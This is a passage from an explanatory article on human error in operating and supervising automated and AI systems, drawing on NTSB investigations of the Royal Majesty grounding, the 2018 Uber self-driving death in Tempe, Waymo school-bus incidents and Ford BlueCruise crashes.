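# Human error in operating and configuring AI systems

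## What counts as human error with an AI system

Human error is an act or omission that departs from what the person intended or what the task required. With AI systems, the term covers events as different as a doctor misreading a risk score and a driver looking away from the road while the car steers itself. In many such events, someone is harmed even though the system works as designed. Psychologists and engineers studied the same pattern in power stations, cockpits and ships' bridges for decades before machine learning, and most of the vocabulary people now apply to AI comes from that work.

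A satnav can illustrate the difference between human error, malfunction and poor design. If the satnav freezes and shows the car three streets behind its real position, that is a malfunction, meaning behaviour that departs from the maker's specification. If it works as specified but shows two identical entries for "Newport", one for the town in Wales and one for the town on the Isle of Wight, a driver may pick the wrong one. The fault is then poor design, because the specification didn't account for towns that share a name. If the entries read "Newport, Wales" and "Newport, Isle of Wight", and a driver in a hurry taps the wrong one, that is human error.

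The two Newport cases differ by a few words on a screen, and the driver does much the same thing in both. Cases between these two, where the screen showed the county but in small grey type, are hard to classify.

With AI, it is also harder to say what counts as a malfunction. If a maker advertises a classifier as right nine times in ten, it can be wrong the tenth time and still meet its specification. Hoffmann's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), which draws on more than 200 recorded incidents, groups errors, malfunctions and biased output as "AI failures". It has separate categories for failures of human oversight and for "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because someone put it in the wrong setting. Hoffmann acknowledges that several of these often occur together.

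### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

The standard classification of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*. He sorted errors by whether the fault lay in the plan or in carrying it out. In a slip, the plan is right but the action goes wrong, as when a driver who wants to go to Wales taps the Isle of Wight as the destination. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when an engineer forgets to switch a system back from its test settings. In a mistake, the person acts as planned but the plan is wrong, as when a driver leaves the braking to the car in the false belief that it will brake for a parked lorry. Reason treated violations separately because the person means to break the rule, though usually without wishing anyone harm. For example, a nurse who silences an alarm that has gone off forty times that shift commits a violation.

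Distinguishing slips, mistakes and violations matters because they have different remedies. Training does little to prevent slips, since the person already knew what to do, but a better screen layout might help. People who make mistakes do need better knowledge. If everyone on the ward commits the same violation, there is probably something wrong with the rule or the alarm.

The weakness of distinguishing slips from mistakes is that the distinction depends on what the person was thinking. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, gives the example of a user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit. The keystrokes are the same whether the user did not look properly, which is a slip, or never knew that there were two units, which is a mistake. Arguments of this kind are one reason the main international standard on device usability dropped its taxonomy of errors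 in 2015.

Reason's other distinction, between active failures and latent conditions, has lasted better. An active failure is an unsafe act by the person at the controls just before the accident. A latent condition is a weakness in design, training or management that goes unnoticed, sometimes for years, until someone's act exposes it. Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident getting through when the holes line up. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, apply this picture to AI and stress that the holes move. A good safety record makes people relax, and local practice drifts away from written procedure. An organisation that was safe when it wrote its rules may no longer follow them when something unusual happens.

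### From "user error" to "use error"

Medical device regulation has the most exact vocabulary for human error, because a manufacturer has to settle before sale which errors it must design against. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a use error as an action, or lack of action, that differed from what the manufacturer expected and led to a result that surprised the user, was not caused solely by device failure, and did or could lead to harm. The definition does not include carelessness or fault as a condition. Because device failure can be a partial cause, the definition can also cover events in which a device fault and a user's error combine.

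Regulators and manufacturers now use the term "use error" for what they used to call "user error". Newman (2019), a usability engineer writing in the trade press, describes the changed treatment of these errors as fundamental to the discipline. The older term blames the user, which gives a company little reason to examine its own interface. IEC's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2020), the international standard usually cited as IEC 62366-1, attributes use errors to inadequate usability in its introduction and describes many devices as hard to learn and use. It defines a use error much as FDA does, as an act or omission that leads to a result other than the one the manufacturer intended or the user expected. It also counts use errors as part of normal use, so a manufacturer cannot dismiss them as somebody else's misconduct.

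A manufacturer can set aside abnormal use, which the IEC defines as a deliberate act or omission that violates normal use and is beyond any further reasonable control through the design of the user interface. The Johner Institute's example is a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's safety alarms to stop them going off. In 2016 the FDA used the phrase "violative or reckless use or sabotage". According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the agency adopted something very close to the IEC's text when it revised the guidance in August 2026. The new definition no longer mentions recklessness and depends more on the limits of design. This makes it hard to judge the technician without asking whether the manufacturer could have reduced the number of false alarms.

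The definition of use error seems to have changed less. FDA's 2022 draft of *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* repeated the 2016 wording. FDA finalised the document in May 2026. humanfactors.ca's *Decision Point D and Other Changes* lists new definitions of abnormal use and use safety among the notable changes but does not mention use error.

ISO 14971, the companion standard on risk management, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". It may be deliberate or accidental. The Johner Institute's example is a patient who shares single-use lancets with the family, against the instructions. It contrasts this with a surgeon who uses a disposable general-surgery scalpel for experimental microsurgery on nerves, which the manufacturer could not reasonably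 foresee. The institute also calls for a clear distinction between failing to anticipate a use and dismissing it as unforeseeable. According to FDA, many use errors come to light only when someone watches people use the device, and their probability is very hard to estimate, so manufacturers should decide what to fix based on how severe the harm could be.

### Four routes to harm

These definitions were developed for devices with buttons and screens, but they also apply fairly well to AI. When people interact with AI systems that are working properly, most of the resulting harm arises in four ways.

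- Someone misreads the output, and takes a score or an answer to mean more than it does.
- Someone misconfigures the system by giving it a wrong threshold, say, or too many permissions. The error becomes a latent condition the moment they save it.
- Someone who should be watching the system stops watching.
- Someone applies the system to a task, or to a group of people, that its makers did not build it for.

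An event can involve more than one of these routes, as well as a bad system. Hoffmann recounts how the testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to detect stand-ins in an English test that immigrants took for United Kingdom visas. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings. The reviewers declared more than half of those tests invalid and called the rest questionable, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations. The software was plainly faulty, but ETS had put the reviewers there to catch faulty flags. They treated each flag as evidence against a person, and apparently nobody looked at the overall flag rate, which was much stronger evidence of faulty software than of cheating.

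Hoffmann's mechanisms do not include a separate category for misconfiguration, even though the person who configures a system may not be present when the harm occurs.

### Why people stop checking

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they still leave the operator the parts they could not automate, along with the job of monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cited earlier experiments in which even motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Taking over also requires skill, which fades without practice. As the automation improves, operators get less practice, and the situations they have to handle become more unusual.

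In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished between misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is relying on automation more than it deserves. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would help, often after too many false alarms. Abuse is when managers and designers automate a job without considering the effect on the people who still work in it. "Misuse" in this sense doesn't imply bad intentions, but Hoffmann uses the word for deliberate harm and ISO uses it for unintended purposes, so "overreliance" is the safer term.

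Overreliance and disuse are hard to treat because reducing one can increase the other. In research that Hoffmann reviews, people who knew little about AI relied more on its recommendations, while people who knew more tended to distrust it too much, and their decisions became less accurate. Explaining the AI's output has also made matters worse in some experiments.

Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and divided overreliance into two kinds. Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works, and it appears mainly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias is following a system's recommendation against other available evidence, or failing to act because the system gave no prompt. They found both in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions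 prevented the bias. They attributed both to attention, since people check the raw evidence less often or look at it without taking it in. If they are right, telling people to concentrate will not achieve much, which is partly why carmakers fit driver-monitoring systems.

People may also defer to an AI system because they fear the consequences of overruling it, rather than out of bias. NarxCare, a tool that American doctors and pharmacists use, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse. Its vendor presents the score as one input among several, but many states require prescribers to consult the program, and in some of them the police can read its data without a warrant. According to Hoffmann, doctors who fear for their licences follow the score and refuse medication to patients who need it. These doctors may understand the score perfectly well, and a course on cognitive bias would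 not change what could happen to them if they overrule it.

The last mechanism is mode error, which is acting as though a system were in a different operating state from the one it is in. Typing a password without noticing that Caps Lock is on is a familiar example. Donald Norman described mode errors as a type of slip around 1980, and Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied them among airline pilots in the 1990s. Cockpit automation could change mode without a command from the crew, so pilots had to keep track of the machine's changes as well as their own.

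### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The Royal Majesty, a cruise ship with 1,509 people aboard, left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers believed it was. The grounding injured nobody and cost about $7 million in damage and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) is an unusually detailed account of a mode error.

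The ship's GPS receiver got its signal through a cable that ran across an area where people sometimes walked. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the cable separated from the antenna. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, as its maker, Raytheon, had designed it to do. Dead reckoning estimates position from compass heading and speed, and on this ship it made no allowance for wind or current. The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and from then on showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a display three inches high. But the display was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. Raytheon had also provided a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had left it unused.

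The autopilot came from another company, STN Atlas. Raytheon's receiver marked its data as invalid when it lost the satellites, but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. Its engineers assumed that a GPS receiver with no satellite position would send blank fields. So the autopilot kept steering by the receiver's estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship west. The remaining safeguard was an alarm that sounded if the GPS position and the autopilot's own dead reckoning differed by more than 200 metres. Both now relied on the same compass and speed log, so they agreed until the ship reached the shoal, and the alarm did not sound.

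The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots repeated its error. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position. The chief officer testified to comparing the two that afternoon and finding them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had made deliberate cross-checks and described the officers as "sailing the map display". Early in the evening, the chief officer saw a radar target when and where the entrance buoy of the Boston traffic lanes should have appeared, and took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck some 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who had the next watch, never saw the following buoy but told the master it had been sighted. Lookouts reported unexpected red lights, and later blue and white water dead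 ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did not act on them.

The NTSB said the error went unnoticed for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage, but by its own log times the grounding came about 33 and a half hours after the first loss of signal.

Nearly all of Reason's categories appear on this one bridge. Leaving the depth alarm at zero, a harbour setting, instead of three metres looks like a lapse, and it may have deprived the crew of as much as 40 minutes' warning. The chief officer's identification of the buoy was a mistake, though a reasonable inference from a false position. The false report to the master was a violation because it broke standing orders. The latent conditions had existed for far longer: the exposed cable, the unused alarm connection, two manufacturers with incompatible assumptions, and three weeks of on-the-job training with no final test.

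Earlier GPS trouble had usually set off the 200-metre alarm, so the crew also came to believe, wrongly, that a silent alarm proved the signal was good. STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and proposed automating this oversight as the next stage of development.

### Whether "human error" explains an accident

In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation, the cruise line's failure to train them, defects in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warning signs. People have long disputed whether the parts about individuals explain anything.

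Sidney Dekker, in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, and David Woods and colleagues, in *Behind Human Error*, hold that "human error" is a judgement people make afterwards, once they know how things turned out. The officers had relied on GPS for about three years, and nobody called it an error while the ship kept arriving in Boston. Hindsight also makes the clues seem more obvious than they were. Ending an investigation at the person is easiest, but it leaves the problems with the cable and the unused alarm in place for the next crew. Williams and Yampolskiy take the same view of AI, and propose studying the properties of systems that come close to accidents instead of looking for a root cause.

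The argument works very well for the chief officer, who saw what looked like the right buoy in the right place. It works less well for the second officer, who had not seen the buoy and testified to reporting it because the GPS showed the ship on track. The display explains the second officer's confidence, but the master had asked whether the buoy had been seen.

Critics of the systems view start from this kind of conduct. In 2009 two American physicians, Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that "no blame" had gone too far in hospitals. They wrote that doctors who habitually fail to clean their hands should be penalized once the hospital has made it easy to do so. The critics worry that if every failure is blamed on the system, nobody has to answer for it. AI makes this worry more pressing. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that punishing an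 AI would be meaningless, so the blame has to fall on a person or a company. The candidates include the owner, the operator, the manufacturer and the designer, and each can blame another.

Dekker argues that an organisation can require someone to account for what they did, and to help put it right, while still looking elsewhere for the cause. The Royal Majesty case mostly supports this. It was fair to hold the second officer accountable for the false report, which was deliberate. Majesty Cruise Line released the officer after the accident, but that did not make any other ship with a similar receiver and autopilot safer. The NTSB sent recommendations to both manufacturers and to the bodies that write the standards. It also concluded that the officers would have learned of the fault shortly after leaving Bermuda if the installer had connected the external alarm.

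## People who supervise self-driving cars: the Tempe death of 2018 and remote assistance

Companies that run self-driving cars employ people to catch the software's mistakes. During testing, this person usually sits behind the wheel and watches the road, ready to take over. Once a company has removed the driver, the person may sit at a desk in another state and respond to the car's requests for guidance.

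On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, after the operator at the wheel failed to stay vigilant. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's logs and cameras, in places to a fraction of a second.

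### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software and with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The operator behind the wheel was Rafaela Vasquez, then 44. At 9:58 pm the car was on its second lap of a test loop and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. It was doing about 44 mph on North Mill Avenue, where the limit is 45. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet further on.

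The radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then kept reclassifying her, which changed the path it expected her to take.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
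| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The changing labels would have done less harm if the software had kept a record of where Herzberg had been. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a "goal" typical of its class. For a vehicle in a lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past positions and treated it as new. It therefore repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary when she had been walking across the road for several seconds. Uber had also not included crossing between junctions as a possible goal for pedestrians. The software could have used her movement alone to predict that she would cross, but only if it had continuously classified her as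 a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds she was too far into the lane for that, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or more abrupt than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The delay gave the software time to recheck the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

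The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car had already slowed slightly, but only because it was preparing for a right turn. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, varying how Herzberg walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation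 assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had moved its radars to another frequency, agreed with Volvo which system's commands took priority, and left the factory braking on.

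### Where the operator was looking

Before the drive, an inward-facing camera recorded Vasquez putting a phone in the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB found that she looked down towards that spot for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue one lap before the crash. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

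Accounts differ on what Vasquez was looking at. A streaming service's records show a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, which showed the route and let her log unusual events, but the tablet's records contradict this. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). If so, some of the distraction came from her employer, though Uber banned phone use while driving.

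The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. Herzberg appears in the car's video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better there than the video suggests. A police officer who drove the car towards a colleague standing with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so that distance overestimates how far away Vasquez would have noticed Herzberg, but nothing blocked Vasquez's view after the radar detected Herzberg.

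### What Uber had done about inattention

When Vasquez started her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other sat in the passenger seat and logged unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both tasks to one person. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the logging simpler, and that the change let it run more cars. The NTSB objected that the operator now sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague beside her who might have seen a hazard, and whose presence would have reminded her of her job.

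Uber could still have watched the operators through its cameras, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they nevertheless identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Using a phone at the wheel was supposed to lead to dismissal, but Uber dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. Finding 18 violators with so few reviews should have made Uber realize that the ban was not working. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had a clean disciplinary record and had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

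Uber's procedure for keeping operators alert was to have them hover their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, but the company had no effective way of dealing with automation complacency. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times. Research that the NTSB reviewed shows that people are worse at detecting a system's failures when failures are rare, so each improvement to the software made the operator's job harder. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds and notifies a supervisor.

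In a concurring statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, argued that Uber's managers had also shown automation complacency by dropping the second person because everything was going so well.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the testing.

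It is not obvious why Vasquez's inattention should be the cause and Uber's decisions only contributions. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would the factory braking, if Volvo's simulation is roughly right. Uber's own revised software also prevented the crash in a simulation, braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Visual Expert, a site on human factors and vision, goes too far in arguing that the NTSB's conclusion contradicts its own analysis of how badly people supervise automation. People in general may be poor monitors, but Vasquez did more than let her attention drift, since she spent a third of the drive looking down. In Reason's terms her phone use was a violation, and the NTSB itself described the behaviour both as deliberate and as a typical effect of complacency.

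### Whether the car worked as designed

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. It was working as Uber had designed it when it suppressed braking for one second, did not brake hard for an unavoidable collision, and discarded the record of Herzberg's movements. It also did not account for a pedestrian there because, the NTSB wrote, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

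Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to scan for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers on test drives. However, Uber had not prepared its software for jaywalkers. Relying on operators to make up for this is defensible in a test programme, where the software is by definition unfinished, but only if the operators are reliable.

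The misclassification is harder to describe as "working as designed". On a strict reading, it could be called a malfunction, because the software could recognise pedestrians and nobody at Uber wanted it to classify a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. But engineers expect an unfinished classifier to make errors, and they do not specify the right answer for every object. The NTSB treated the error as a limitation that Uber should have anticipated and covered with other safeguards.

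The car and the operator are better considered together, because Uber had made the operator its main defence in an emergency. That arrangement gave her no warning of the emergency until 0.2 seconds before impact and had no way to detect that she was not watching. Most of the software worked as specified, but the specification was adequate only if a person paid attention throughout every shift.

### The prosecution

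Prosecutors decided on Uber's liability first. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber, so the case went to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 Yavapai's county attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Her office did not explain its reasons, as the law firm Jones Day pointed out in *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019). She recommended an expert analysis of the video to determine what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

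Vasquez's case took more than four years longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court can reclassify as a misdemeanour once the defendant completes probation. According to NHPR, her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision and argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Uber had also given her logging to do on a tablet, but she had not touched the tablet for the last 19 minutes of the trip.

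Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, but Uber faced some other consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona programme after the state's governor suspended its permission to test, as Fortune (2019) reported. In 2020 it announced the sale of its whole self-driving unit for $4 billion, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023).

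### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) named this kind of outcome before prosecutors had charged anyone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame for a failure despite having had limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

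Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and the first headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the amount of cooling water, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the clogged filters that started the accident.

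Elish notes that under the certification rules for aircraft autopilots, an autopilot counts as functioning correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. Uber's emergency design was similar but had no fixed warning time.

Elish expects operators to take the blame mostly in the immediate aftermath of well-publicised accidents. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The publicity came nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then inquiries had assigned the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, broadcasters were soon replaying video of Vasquez glancing down, and the police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault.

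Vasquez is nevertheless an awkward example for the theory. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on misleading instruments, but she could see the road through the windscreen. Unlike the owner of a private car with partial automation, she was an employee with three weeks of training whom Uber paid to watch the road. She knew about the phone ban and could have taken control by touching the brake. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. It would be unreasonable if her job had been to wait for the alert, but her job was to watch the road, and the NTSB's estimate for someone doing so was two to four seconds.

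The reply establishes that Vasquez deserved some of the blame, but not that she deserved all of the criminal blame. She controlled where she looked, but not the one-second delay, the disabled braking, the empty passenger seat or the unwatched recordings. Elish's definition, which depends on the operator having "limited control", fits those decisions much better than the phone. Polk may have had good legal grounds for clearing Uber, since a crime is often harder to prove against a company than against a driver. Without published reasons, nobody can tell whether she weighed the company's decisions and found them lawful or regarded the person at the wheel as the natural defendant.

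### Remote assistance and the Austin school buses

Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. When the software cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote assistance agent, who looks at live video from the car and replies. Waymo has compared this to phoning a friend. It says the software does not rely solely on the agent's answer and stays in control throughout. Agents also help after accidents. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

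On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car approaching from the other direction was the first vehicle to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

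The agent's answer was wrong, but the NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet nonetheless headlined its story *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see or how long the agent took to reply, so it is impossible to tell whether the agent overlooked the lights, saw a poor picture or misunderstood the question.

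The question was poorly designed because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a "No" could apply to either. A wrong "No" was also far more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because it sent the car past children getting on a bus instead of keeping an empty car waiting a little longer. A cautious design might require a second opinion before the car acts on a "No", or have the agent confirm that the stop arms are folded. Whatever other inputs Waymo's software used, they did not stop the car from acting on a wrong answer.

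Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so the agent's error did not produce unusually bad driving by local standards. But in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, roughly estimated that over a longer period Waymo's record of school bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. The buses' cameras and the school district's complaints may have brought more of Waymo's violations to light.

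Federal regulators had already opened an evaluation in October 2025, after a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus in Atlanta (School Transportation News, *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*). By December, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 violations since the start of the school year. Waymo then recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update, but the violations continued. The Austin school district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to Audacy. School Bus Fleet later reported that a Senate investigation had raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistance.

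### Watching and answering

Test operators like Vasquez have to watch for hours while almost nothing happens and notice danger unprompted. Remote agents like the one in Novi start work when a question arrives, so they do not have to sustain attention on an empty road. But they have less context than Vasquez, who had been travelling down North Mill Avenue and could look wherever she chose. A remote agent joins a scene already under way, sees it through the car's cameras, and has to answer the question in the form the software presents it.

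Test operators and remote agents therefore need different remedies. For test operators, a second person in the car and a camera that detects when they look away from the road are sensible measures. A remote agent could be fully attentive and still give the wrong answer, so Waymo would do better to improve the wording of the questions, the picture the agent sees and the checks on risky answers.

Blame may also fall differently with remote assistance. Vasquez was on video in the driver's seat, and prosecutors could treat her much like any other motorist. The NTSB does not name the agent in Novi. Waymo issued the recall and is a party to the investigation, along with the school district. That makes it harder to make one worker the defendant, although the School Bus Fleet headline shows how readily people still blame "human error".

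Remote assistance also works only when the car can wait for a reply. The Waymo car had stopped and could have stayed where it was. Uber's car was travelling at 44 mph and hit Herzberg less than six seconds after detecting her, too little time for an agent in another state to receive a question, study the video and reply. The software might not have sent a question anyway, because until 1.2 seconds before impact it had a plan that it calculated would avoid her.

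## Drivers who stopped watching: the Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

Drivers who use partial driving automation (Level 2) have much the same job as Uber's test operators, but without the training. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road at all times and take over when the system fails. Ford's version, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, while a camera on the steering column checks where they are looking.

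In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles eight days apart, killing three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) is the fullest account of both crashes. The investigators found no mechanical defect in either car, and they found that the driver-monitoring system had rated both drivers as attentive for the last five seconds before impact.

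### The two crashes

At 9:48 pm on 24 February, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, following directions to a charging station. BlueCruise was in hands-free mode and the car was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V was standing in the centre lane. The road was straight, dry and lit, and a driver could see the Honda from about 1,300 feet away, which is 12 seconds at that speed. A woman ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda, and the Ford ran into the back of it, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Honda's driver had about four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver to be intoxicated, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped.

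At 3:16 am on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through a work zone with a 45 mph limit on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another car swerved around them, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford was again in hands-free mode, and neither it nor its driver braked or steered away before it hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out.

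### Why the cars did not slow down

BlueCruise relies on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. A vehicle counts as stationary only if the sensors have never detected it moving, so the rule does not cover a car that brakes to a halt in front of the Ford. A driver who has often felt the car slow for braking traffic has little reason to suspect that it will not slow for a vehicle that is already stopped.

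Ford's reason was the risk of false alarms. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but often picks up reflections from bridges, signs and barriers. If a car passed a thousand such objects for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistook one in a hundred of them for a vehicle, it would brake for nothing ten times for every real obstacle it braked for. The problem is worse at highway speeds, because the car has to identify obstacles from further away and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Uber had delayed emergency braking in its test cars because it was also worried about false alarms.

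The trade-off is real, and drivers might well switch off a system that kept braking for bridges. But Ford's solution leaves the driver to handle a rare hazard with little time to react, so the driver needs to know about it. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control "is not a crash warning or avoidance system", but does not mention that it will ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph.

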